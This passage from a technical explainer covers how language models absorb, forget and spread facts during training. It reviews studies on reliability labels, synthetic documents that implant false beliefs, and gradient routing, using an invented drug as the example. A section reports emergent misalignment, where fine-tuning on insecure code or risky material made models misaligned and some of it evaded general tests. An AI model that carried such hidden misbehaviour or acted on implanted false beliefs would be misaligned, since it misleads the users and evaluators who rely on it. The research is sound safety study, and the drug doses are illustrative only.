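### Two ways to reduce priming

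The first remedy that Sun and colleagues tested, which they call the stepping-stone method, is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, one original text claims that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as a bright red-orange, which makes the word "vermilion" much easier to predict when it appears.

They applied the method to 48 texts, the four that had caused the most priming for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Choosing the most extreme cases may exaggerate the improvement, because some of them would probably have scored lower on a second run anyway. But two other kinds of rewriting, rearranging the text and adding consequences of the claim, reduced priming less. That supports the idea that the keyword's low probability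 partly causes the priming.

The second remedy changes the weights after training on the text. The researchers compare each weight with its value 20 steps earlier and cancel the largest 8% of the changes:

w_new = w_old + m · Δw

Here Δw is the change in a weight, and m is 0 for the largest 8% of changes and 1 for the rest. In PaLM 2, cancelling the largest 8% lowered the median priming score by 96%, left memorisation largely intact and didn't worsen predictions on Wikipedia text. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama. Cancelling only 4% of the changes had a mild effect.

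While testing which changes matter, the researchers found that the model retained both the text and the priming when they kept only the largest 15% of changes, but priming fell when they kept the next 15% instead. This was surprising because earlier research had found that the largest changes are the ones worth keeping.

A model's memory of a claim and the claim's spread (priming) may depend partly on different weight changes, which could help separate the tiers. The evidence is still thin. The researchers selected changes by size alone and couldn't explain why it worked. In their 2024 experiments, cancelling the largest 20% of the changes from a false text completely erased the memory of it. Those experiments used different models and procedures, but the range in which the method removes priming and keeps the claim may still be narrow.

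Both remedies leave the claim in shared weights, so the developer still can't switch it off. They also don't prevent overwriting, because both aim to preserve what the new text says.

### Learning facts that the model did not know

Training a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it has already learned, even when the new facts are true. The standard evidence is an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and varied how many of the answers were new to the model.

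To find out what the model already knew, they put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, and sorted the facts into four groups:

| Category | Most likely answer | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not needed |
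| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct |

The first three groups count as Known. The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts and tested the models on other questions.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones. Its accuracy on other questions was usually highest after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that stage the Unknown examples had done almost no harm, and removing them from the training set made little difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the training set, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen, most of all where the share of Unknown facts was high. A simple linear equation described the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

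accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the share of the training set made up of Known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for Unknown examples. If the training set is half Known and half Unknown, a model that has learned all of the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones (K = 0.5, U = 0) should score about 40.6%. Once it has also learned the Unknown examples (U = 0.5), its score should fall to about 36.4%.

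These averages include many questions that the model could never answer, so the loss is clearer for facts it originally knew well. After training only on Unknown facts, the model's accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Training for just as long on HighlyKnown facts left it at 98.4%. An all-Unknown training set is an extreme case, and the model still scored 95.5% when trained on the natural mixture of categories.

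The Unknown facts in this experiment were true and had in common only that the model couldn't produce them, so the experiment's categories don't correspond to the two tiers. The leaflet for a rare drug contains verified facts that a model may never have learned, and training on it could do the same kind of damage. A developer therefore has to protect what the model learned from leaflets when training it on other leaflets, as well as when training it on the forum.

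### Forgetting or a bad habit?

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training the model to give answers its existing knowledge doesn't support might teach it to do so in general. In support of this, the damage extended to seven kinds of question that were absent from the training set. For example, learning unknown locations could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. The effect was weaker on these questions, with a coefficient of −3.0 for Unknown facts, compared with −8.3 on the kinds of question in the training set.

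Replacing the answers to all Unknown training questions with "I don't know" led the model to decline over 40% of the test questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 61.8% both at the best stopping point and after 50 passes through the training data. With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between the same two points. The replacement seems to work as a remedy, but the cause of the decline remains unclear because the replacement removes both the training signal to answer without knowledge and the new facts that might have disturbed the old ones.

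The study used a single model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on three others, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on HighlyKnown facts left out of training. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the test facts rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When the training set contained no Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below the accuracy they kept when trained on known facts alone.

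A further experiment tested three explanations for why learning new facts damages old ones, by teaching the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model was learning to give unsupported answers, both kinds of name should do similar damage. If it was running out of capacity, the damage should depend on the number of new facts. If new facts were interfering with similar old ones, the realistic names should do more damage.

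The results favour interference. With a million new facts, realistic names reduced accuracy on known places by 39 points, while random codes reduced it by no more than 4. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by swapping one or two fragments for pieces of code. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the damage increased with the similarity between the new names and real cities inside the original model:

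| Type of name | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two fragments replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One fragment replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is bad news for drug names, many of which share syllables as well as subject matter.

The model may still have a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues measured how often it lost answers that it had known, but the habit would mainly show on questions that it had never been able to answer. In a small experiment reported in *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. As soon as it began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions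 about people it had never encountered. If larger models behave the same way, even training only on verified facts would produce the habit.

### Which facts are lost, and where

Zucchet and colleagues also trained their model on biographies of a second group of people. Its performance on the first group collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the second. Mixing old biographies back into the training data, a method called replay, helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. The attention patterns barely changed throughout. A simple network with one MLP layer and no attention behaved in much the same way, which suggests that the damage is mainly to facts stored in MLP layers.

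Kaplan and colleagues found something similar by freezing parts of their smallest model. When they trained only the MLP layers, the model learned 94% of the new facts and forgot about as many old ones as with ordinary training. When they trained only attention, it kept the old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. Their appendix reports that training all the attention weights in the larger models could still cause forgetting, so the difference between MLP and attention layers may be less clear there. Among the parts they compared in the smallest model, the amount of forgetting depended on how many new facts the model learned. Training only a part of the network that can't learn from the forum would protect what the model learned from the leaflets, but it would defeat the purpose of training on the forum.

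Facts that the model knew less firmly suffered more. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell by about 21 points, compared with about 13 for HighlyKnown ones. The researchers' theory gives a reason for this:

Pr[forget] ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

The margin m is the correct answer's lead over its closest rival. S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact and all the new ones, η is the step size, d is the number of dimensions, and g is a function that falls as its input rises. Quadrupling the number of new facts while keeping the same average squared overlap quadruples S, so an old fact would need twice the lead to be equally safe. The researchers use the formula to judge which facts are at greater risk, and don't expect it to predict exact rates. By this reasoning, a dose that appears in only one leaflet would be among the easiest facts to lose, even if the regulator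 had checked it carefully.

Another remedy, self-distillation, needs no separate parameters. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before it learns the new facts, and adds a penalty to the training loss when the new model's predictions move away from the copy's. This reduced forgetting of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new ones. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, as did the adapter method LoRA. Evidently, even a small change in the weights can disturb many answers if it is in the wrong direction.

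Self-distillation might do less for talvexine, because the new facts in these experiments filled gaps in what the model knew and weren't meant to replace a well-known answer. If the model were trained on a forum post that says 60 mg, the penalty would push its answer towards 40 mg and the ordinary loss would push it towards 60 mg. The result would depend on how strongly the developer weighted each.

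### When the new claim contradicts the old one

Training a model on data that contradicts facts it has learned may also damage its knowledge of unrelated facts. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. When the second set introduced new facts, the models mostly kept the original ones. When it contradicted facts they had already learned, the models also lost much of their unrelated knowledge.

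This doesn't quite fit the finding that new facts alone cause forgetting, but the number of facts may explain part of the difference. Kaplan and colleagues used 8,000 Unknown facts in their main experiment, and the loss was a few points with only 1,000 invented places. Clemente and colleagues note that their dataset was too small to strain the larger models much.

They then tried to limit the damage by controlling which neurons could change. They recorded how strongly earlier training had affected each neuron, and in one condition let the new facts update only neurons that it had affected little. This helped the models keep old facts when the new ones did not contradict them. When the new facts did contradict old ones, no choice of neurons prevented the damage, which also occurred with LoRA.

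This is probably the most worrying result so far for the two tiers, because the forum contradicts the leaflet directly. However, the models were fairly small and old, and nothing in the training text marked the contradictory claims as coming from a different source. The updated neurons also stayed active during testing, so the experiment gives little evidence about what would have happened if the researchers had switched them off.

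They also found that simple classifiers could identify a statement as new, familiar or contradictory with high accuracy, using the model's internal activity and the gradients that the statement would produce. A developer could run such a check before training to find forum posts that conflict with what the model has learned from the leaflets.

### More than facts can spread

Training on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial material, its rate of misaligned answers in an evaluation of general behaviour rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

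In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then gave toxic answers to general questions. Training on secure code did not cause this, nor did training on insecure code that the data presented as educational. The context around a bad example can evidently change what the model learns from it, which gives some reason to think that reliability labels could help.

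Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, so a forum that encourages people to exceed the limit might influence more than the model's answers about doses. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, described in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), mixing in other data or adding harmless training afterwards hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared when prompts resembled the original training data. A switched-on test that used only general questions could therefore miss it.

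### What separate parameters could stop

Suppose the developer first trains the model on the leaflets, then freezes all its weights and lets the forum posts update only a set of reserved parameters. Switching off those parameters restores the earlier model exactly, which removes any overwriting, spread, forgetting, habit or broader change in behaviour that came from the forum. If the model learns from both tiers at the same time, this is no longer guaranteed, because the shared weights may adapt to the reserved parameters or pick up forum content.

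The reserved parameters offer much less protection while they are active. For a single linear layer, it makes no difference whether the forum's changes ΔW are added to the existing matrix W or stored beside it:

(W + ΔW) x = Wx + ΔWx

The output is the same for every input x. If the leaflet gives "40" a lead of 3 points and the forum's parameters add 4 points to "60", the model answers 60 mg in either case. Drugs with similar keys still receive part of the push towards "60". Overwriting, spread and interference with other facts can all continue, even though every original weight is intact. This may partly explain why neither LoRA nor careful selection of neurons solved the problem of contradictions.

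To prevent these effects during use, something has to control when the reserved parameters contribute. They could stay off for a plain question about a dose and turn on when someone asks what patients report. A model might store the two tiers in different places and still not turn the reserved parameters on and off reliably.

Even a perfect barrier between the tiers would not prevent all of the damage. The leaflets also contain facts that are new to the model, and learning them can make it forget other verified facts or strengthen its tendency to make up answers. Both effects occur within the high-confidence tier, so the developer would have to address them during training, by stopping early, using self-distillation or teaching the model to answer "I don't know".

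## Labelling training data by reliability

The easiest way to separate reliable from unreliable material is to label it. Before training, the developer adds a marker to the start of every document, such as the name of its website or a word for its reliability tier, and then trains a standard transformer as usual. The developer hopes that the model will learn to connect each claim with its marker and draw on the more reliable documents when it answers.

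In the simplest case, a label removes the conflict between the tiers. Without labels, the best prediction after "The maximum daily dose of talvexine is" gives 60 mg a probability equal to the forum's share of the documents. With labels, the text before the number differs between the tiers, and the best predictions are

p̂(60 | forum label, prompt) = 1

p̂(60 | leaflet label, prompt) = 0

no matter how many forum posts there are. But a patient who asks about the dose types neither label. If every training document had a label, nothing in the training loss determines the answer to an unlabelled question. The developer could add the leaflet label to each question automatically, or hope that the model has learned to prefer the leaflets by default. Most of the experiments below test this default. (Other researchers mark the origin of text in the prompt, as Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin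 Is All You Need*, do inside the transformer itself, but this separates parts of the prompt and not what the model learned in training.)

### Two random strings as sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a model can learn from training alone to rely on one source more than another. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random aliases. Some training documents were definitions, which linked an alias to a person ("xyz Cleopatra"). Others were questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". The definition of an alias and the questions about it were always in separate documents, so the model had to connect them through its weights.

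Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. In the first stage of training, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the question-and-answer documents, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might link the alias "abc" to Socrates, while the answers about "abc" described someone who had lived in the UK. Because the strings were random, the model could learn the tags' meanings only from this pattern.

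In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, all of which were correct, whichever tag they had. It later answered questions about the people better when the definition had the reliable tag, whereas a model that ignored the tags would have done equally well on both groups. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later documents.

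The training loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags. The model had apparently learned both sets of sentences about equally well, but used one set more than the other when answering questions. A developer would similarly want the model to be able to reproduce the forum posts on request without letting them influence its answers about the maximum dose.

This experiment is also one of the few that separate data by reliability. Both tags covered the same kinds of people and the same questions, so the model couldn't use subject matter to distinguish them.

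### How reliable the tag has to be

Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so the researchers varied the percentage of definitions with the reliable tag that were correct, and made the same percentage of definitions with the unreliable tag wrong. At 50%, the tags carried no information and the model ignored them. As the percentage rose, the model used the tags more. At 95%, it relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct ones with the unreliable tag.

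A label can therefore be useful even if the source makes occasional mistakes. But the model treats each claim as being as reliable as its source. If a leaflet misprinted the dose, a model trained this way would probably rate the misprint as reliable, even if patients had reported the correct figure.

The tag's position matters too. In the standard arrangement, the tag came first, then the alias, then the person. When the tag came last, the effect disappeared on direct questions about names and was weaker on the other questions. A transformer predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a tag at the end can't affect how it predicts the claim. A developer labelling a forum post "unverified" should therefore put the tag at the top.

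The effect became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened as the researchers used more examples for each update, and practically vanished when every update used the whole dataset. Accuracy also fell overall under those conditions, so the cause of the weakening is unclear. A weak version of the effect also appeared in a very small transformer trained from scratch on a number puzzle, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on what a model has learned from ordinary text.

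In the second stage, the researchers also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about names, the model did better with these than with definitions that had the reliable tag, which doesn't fit the simple account. The researchers couldn't explain this, and when they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag. If the original result held in larger models, unlabelled text could have more influence than text that the developer had labelled as verified.

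### How a tag can change what an update does

A small step of gradient descent on a definition d changes the loss on a question q by approximately

ΔL(q) ≈ −η ∇L(d) · ∇L(q)

where η is the step size. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the sentence without any effect on the answer.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the cosine between these gradients for the second-stage definitions before the model had trained on any of them, and found that it was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The tag at the start of a document can evidently influence whether an update changes answers elsewhere. The researchers don't know what produces this alignment during the first stage.

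They also considered whether the model might store both kinds of definition and learn to retrieve only the reliable ones. To test this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict from a question about an alias which tag its definition had carried. With the standard word order, the probes did no better than guessing, so the model was probably not looking up the tag when it answered.

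This could stop an instruction to ignore unverified claims from working, because the model may have no usable record of a claim's tier when someone asks about the drug. However, the probes succeeded when the alias came before the tag, probably because the model had to learn to predict the tag from the alias. Wording such as "Talvexine, unverified: the maximum daily dose is 60 mg" might therefore leave a clearer record than a label before the drug's name.

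### Source names and junk data

Labels can also affect how many facts a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their invented biographies with junk, which made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models' capacity for useful facts was about 20 times lower than that of models trained for 100 exposures without junk. Compared with the same junk-free models, the gap shrank to 3 times after 300 exposures and 1.3 times after 1,000.

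The researchers then added a special token to the start of every useful document. With 100 exposures, this reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model can learn from the data which websites are valuable, without being told. For a rare drug whose leaflet appears only a few times in the corpus, a source name could determine whether the model learns the dose.

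This experiment doesn't show that a label can separate contradictory claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that the usefulness of a text in this experiment depended on how often documents about its subject appeared, while in their own experiment it depended on whether the source agreed with other data. If a forum repeats 60 mg in hundreds of posts, a model could therefore learn that the forum's label also marks text worth storing.

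The exact factors may not apply to other mixtures of data, where a label might restore more or less of the lost capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that when developers mix a small, knowledge-rich dataset with web text, what the model learns from that dataset can change abruptly.

### Training on documents marked as false

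In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested plain statements that a document is false, as part of a larger project on giving models false beliefs for safety research. They measure "belief depth" by whether a model applies a claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim under challenge, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true claims.

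They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model with 70 billion parameters, and 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
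| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and fine-tuned a model on the mixture with LoRA, normally for one claim at a time. At about 500 tokens per document, the training data contained about 20 million tokens supporting each claim.

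To test how widely models applied a false claim, the researchers set tasks that depended on it only indirectly. For example, they asked a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told models that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The false claims usually influenced the indirect tasks and survived the challenges, although egregiously false ones were less robust. Claims that the researchers put only in the prompt also affected the indirect tasks, but models often abandoned them when challenged.

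The apparent credibility of the source made little difference to how well the models learned the claims. The researchers tested this by rewriting the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, invented but believable, or missing altogether. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the models' belief on some measures, which could slightly favour leaflets over forum posts. But that rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the style may not be the cause.

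The researchers then put a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document. The short version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. Both reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the other three classes. More conspicuous warnings, including one that attributed the document to a fake country called Makebelievistan, didn't help either.

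The models could interpret the disclaimers. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false. But they evidently didn't use this ability while learning from the same documents, much as the models in *The SMeL Test* identified dubious sources in a prompt and relied on them anyway.

This is discouraging for a label such as "unverified", which is weaker than "false". A limit of 60 mg is also plausible, since many drugs have a limit, so it is the kind of claim that the disclaimers did not weaken.

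### Pretending, and a marker that limits priming

One kind of label did prevent the model from adopting the false claims. The researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt described the false story, labelled it as false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave answers that relied on the claim in any of the four classes.

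A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents worked less well. It stopped models from believing the egregious claims and made them less likely to choose the false account over the true one when shown both, but they still came to believe the other claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the instruction to pretend directs the updates towards whatever part of the model handles role-play and away from the part that answers truthfully. If so, a developer might do better to present forum posts as a patient's words in a conversation than to mark them as unreliable.

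The researchers also put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document when training all of the main models. They excluded it from the training loss, so the models learned to continue from the marker but not to produce it. Together, the marker and the added web text reduced priming, so the models brought up the false claim much less often in unrelated answers. Belief in the claim remained strong on direct questions, even without the marker. A source marker can apparently limit how far a false claim spreads without stopping it from replacing the correct answer.

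### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to see how models trained without disclaimers represented the false claims. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the claims they had taught the model. The probe usually classified the new claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false. The most egregious claims were the main exception.

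A stricter test looked for any sign that would separate the false claims from genuine knowledge. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B twenty false and twenty true claims, and added twenty subjects it hadn't trained on. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probes recognised most of the false claims but missed all of those dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five in the class before it.

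Even when a probe succeeds, the model may still treat the claim as true. The synthetic documents used words that express surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the researchers suspect that the probe detected this difference. The test suggests that reading the model's internal activity after training is unlikely to separate the two tiers. A probe would probably identify an absurd claim, such as a limit of 7,300 mg, but miss a plausible one.

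### Making acceptance depend on a tag

A model can learn to accept claims only when a certain marker is present, if its training includes examples of what to do without the marker. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any claim inside a special tag as true. They used the same kind of synthetic documents, but put a prompt before each one with its central claim inside the tag, and trained the model only on the document. Their main model trained on 1,025 claims, with about 500 documents for each.

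They then put claims the model had never seen inside the tag and asked questions about them. They measured the belief rate, which is the share of answers that follow the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. They report that the rate on simple questions rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.86 after training on 10,000 claims. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" also appeared much less often in a readout of the trained model's internal activity than in the original's, which suggests that the trained model wasn't merely answering as if the claims were true while internally representing them as false.

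This dependence on the tag required extra training data. When the researchers trained only on the documents, the model accepted false claims even without the tag, at a rate of 0.56. They therefore added ordinary questions with an empty tag, an irrelevant tag or no tag, paired with the original model's answers. They also compared three learning rates, and only the lowest kept acceptance of false claims without the tag at its original level.

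Under repeated objections, the model gave up the tagged claims more often than claims learned from thousands of documents. When the researchers applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters, that model followed the tagged claims about 90% of the time, but it followed them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. The larger model mostly treated the tag as an instruction.

The experiment also differs from the talvexine case because its tag contained the claim itself, which the model could read while answering. A label on forum posts would only name the source, and the model would have to recall "60 mg" from its weights. The results show that training can teach a model when to accept a claim it can read, but they are weaker evidence that a model can store two answers in its weights and choose between them by label.

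### Why some labels worked and others did not

The results most likely depended on whether the label had helped the model predict anything earlier in training. In the two-stage experiment, the model could better predict the answers in other documents by using the reliable definitions and ignoring the unreliable ones. In the junk-data experiment, the special token marked facts that would come up again. The tagged-claims experiment included ordinary questions that showed the model how to answer when the tag was absent.

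In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the model was trained on false documents with disclaimers that they were false. It still had to predict the text after each disclaimer, and making the false claim more likely lowered the loss. The training data included no questions whose correct answers contradicted these documents, so nothing in the training rewarded the model for keeping the claim out of its other answers.

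The ordinary meaning of a label seems to have some influence. In a small additional experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model relied more on the "is" statements when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person had lived. The words' meaning was apparently not enough to control how the model used the claim in further reasoning.

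Other differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap. The two-stage experiment gave each new alias one short definition, repeated over ten passes, and compared the two tags with each other. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for one claim and measured whether the model came to believe it at all. Such heavy repetition might hide a small effect of a disclaimer. In their tests without disclaimers, belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a comparison within that range would be more likely to reveal an effect.

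A more direct test would first teach the model what the disclaimer implies about reliability. For example, a developer could take 1,000 drugs on which the leaflets and the forum disagree, label every document, and add questions whose answers always follow the leaflet. The developer would then train the model on labelled documents about talvexine, without any questions. If the model answered 40 mg to a plain question, and 60 mg when someone asked what patients report, the label would have worked for a conflict that the developer hadn't resolved in advance.

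The developer would have to build this history deliberately, because a model can also learn a misleading one. In *Formality is Favored*, models came to prefer whichever source agreed with most of the other data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could make an unreliable source appear consistent.

### What a label leaves shared

Even when labelling works, training on both tiers updates the same weights, so the developer has no separate component to switch off. Removing the forum label from a prompt may change the answer, but it doesn't remove the forum data's influence on the weights.

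The interference formula shows how much a label can help inside a single layer. Suppose the key for a labelled sentence is the sum of a content vector of length 1 and a label vector of length a, at right angles to each other and to the other tier's label. The leaflet and the forum post then have the same content vector but different label vectors. An update on the forum post changes the output for the leaflet by a fraction

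1 / (1 + a²)

of the full change. Without a label (a = 0), the whole change applies to the leaflet as well. With a label vector half as long as the content vector, 80% still does, and with equal lengths the figure is 50%. To bring it down to 10%, the label vector would have to be three times as long as the content vector.

An unlabelled question has only the content vector as its key, and the formula gives it the same fraction as the labelled leaflet. The forum's update therefore affects both equally. A stronger label protects both, but an unlabelled question about side effects can then draw less on what patients wrote.

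## Masking gradients so that each tier trains its own parameters

Gradient masking, unlike a label, controls which weights a document can update. When the model trains on a forum post, the developer computes the gradient as usual, then sets it to zero for every weight except those reserved for forum content. The model can then store what it learns from the post only in those weights.

In its strictest form, this method leaves the shared weights exactly as they would have been if the forum's text had been left out of training. The published versions relax it, partly so that the rest of the model can learn something from the restricted data and partly because real datasets are never completely labelled. Researchers have tested these versions on topics and languages, and some of the relaxations probably work only because different topics and languages use visibly different words.

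### When the separation is exact

Let θ stand for the shared weights and φ for the reserved parameters, such as a group of extra MLP neurons. Writing φ = 0 means that they add nothing to the residual stream. The developer follows two rules:

- On a leaflet, the model runs with φ = 0, and only θ changes.
- On a forum post, the model runs with both sets active, and only φ changes.

A leaflet x then changes the shared weights by ordinary gradient descent,

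θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ, 0; x)

and a forum post leaves them alone. Imagine a second run that starts from the same random weights and goes through the same leaflets in the same order, but has no forum posts. If the two runs have the same θ before a leaflet, they also have the same θ after it, because the update depends only on θ and the leaflet. The forum posts in between change nothing. The shared weights therefore end up identical, number for number, to those of a retrained reference with the same random seed. The model passes the switched-off test by construction, with no leakage.

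This argument holds whatever the documents discuss, so it applies to two sentences that differ only in the dose as well as to documents on virology and cybersecurity.

The rest of the training procedure has to follow the rules too. Most developers use an optimiser called AdamW, which moves each weight by roughly

Δθ = −η ( m / √v + λθ )

where m is a running average of past gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and λθ is a small pull towards zero. If the developer gives this optimiser a gradient of zero for a forum post, m typically shrinks by only a tenth, so the shared weights keep moving in the direction of earlier leaflets. The developer has to skip the step for the shared weights altogether. The schedule that lowers η during training must count only the leaflets, and any limit on the total size of an update must apply to θ and φ separately.

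This guarantee also means that nothing in the forum can improve the shared weights. If patients describe a side effect in words that no leaflet uses, only the reserved parameters can encode those words, and the model loses them when the developer switches those parameters off. The developer could get the same θ more simply by training on the leaflets first and adding an adapter for the forum afterwards. Training on both tiers in a single run helps the shared weights only if the developer lets some of the forum's gradient reach them.

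The guarantee also has a gap, because the rules train θ alone on leaflets and θ with φ on forum posts, but never θ with φ on leaflets. Suppose that the shared weights give "40" a lead of 3 points over "60" and that no other answer matters. If predicting the forum posts well requires giving "60" a probability of 90%, "60" needs a lead of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 points, so φ must learn to add 5.2 points to it. If the shared weights had learned the leaflet better and given "40" a lead of 6, φ would have learned to add 8.2. φ adds the same amount when the model is asked a plain question about the dose, so learning the leaflet better doesn't protect the answer while φ is active.

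### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general way to control which data update which parts of a network. Ordinary training computes gradients backwards, from the loss to each earlier step of the calculation. Gradient routing puts a weight on every connection along the way:

∂̃L/∂v = Σᵤ α_{vu} (∂̃L/∂u) (∂u/∂v)

Here v is one step of the calculation and u runs over the steps that use its output. Setting α = 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. If α = 0 for a connection, no learning signal passes through it. The developer can choose different α's for every document or every token. The forward calculation stays the same, so the reserved part contributes to every prediction during training, but the exact condition requires it to be off whenever the shared weights change.

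A small experiment with images shows why masking alone may not divide up what a network can represent. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on handwritten digits. The compressed version had 32 numbers, and they routed the digits 0–4 to one half and 5–9 to the other. A separate decoder that could read only the second half rebuilt 5–9 with an average error of 0.08 and 0–4 with an error of 0.32. But this split required an added penalty on large values in the compressed version. Without the penalty, even an autoencoder trained only on 5–9 rebuilt 0–4 with an error of 0.08, apparently because general features of pen strokes were enough. In the same way, shared weights that have never learned from a forum post will be able to process most of what patients write, and so would a retrained reference model.

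For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They added neurons to a 28-million-parameter transformer and trained it on children's stories. In stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons on selected tokens, sometimes to below zero, so that the new neurons did most of the learning. They then deleted the new neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage. They compared this procedure with filtering, which drops the labelled stories and trains a model from scratch on the rest. When some forest stories had no label, the procedure removed more knowledge of forests than filtering did. When all of them were labelled, filtering was more robust to retraining on forest stories. The routed model also became worse at the other stories, and the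 more data they routed to the new neurons, the worse it became.

They then scaled up to a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, probably because the rest of the network had come to depend on them, since they were active in every prediction. After a short repair on web text and some retraining on two virology documents, the loss remained 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on web text. The method did concentrate knowledge of virology in the chosen neurons, but deleting them left the model far from a retrained reference until the researchers repaired it.

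### Selective Gradient Masking

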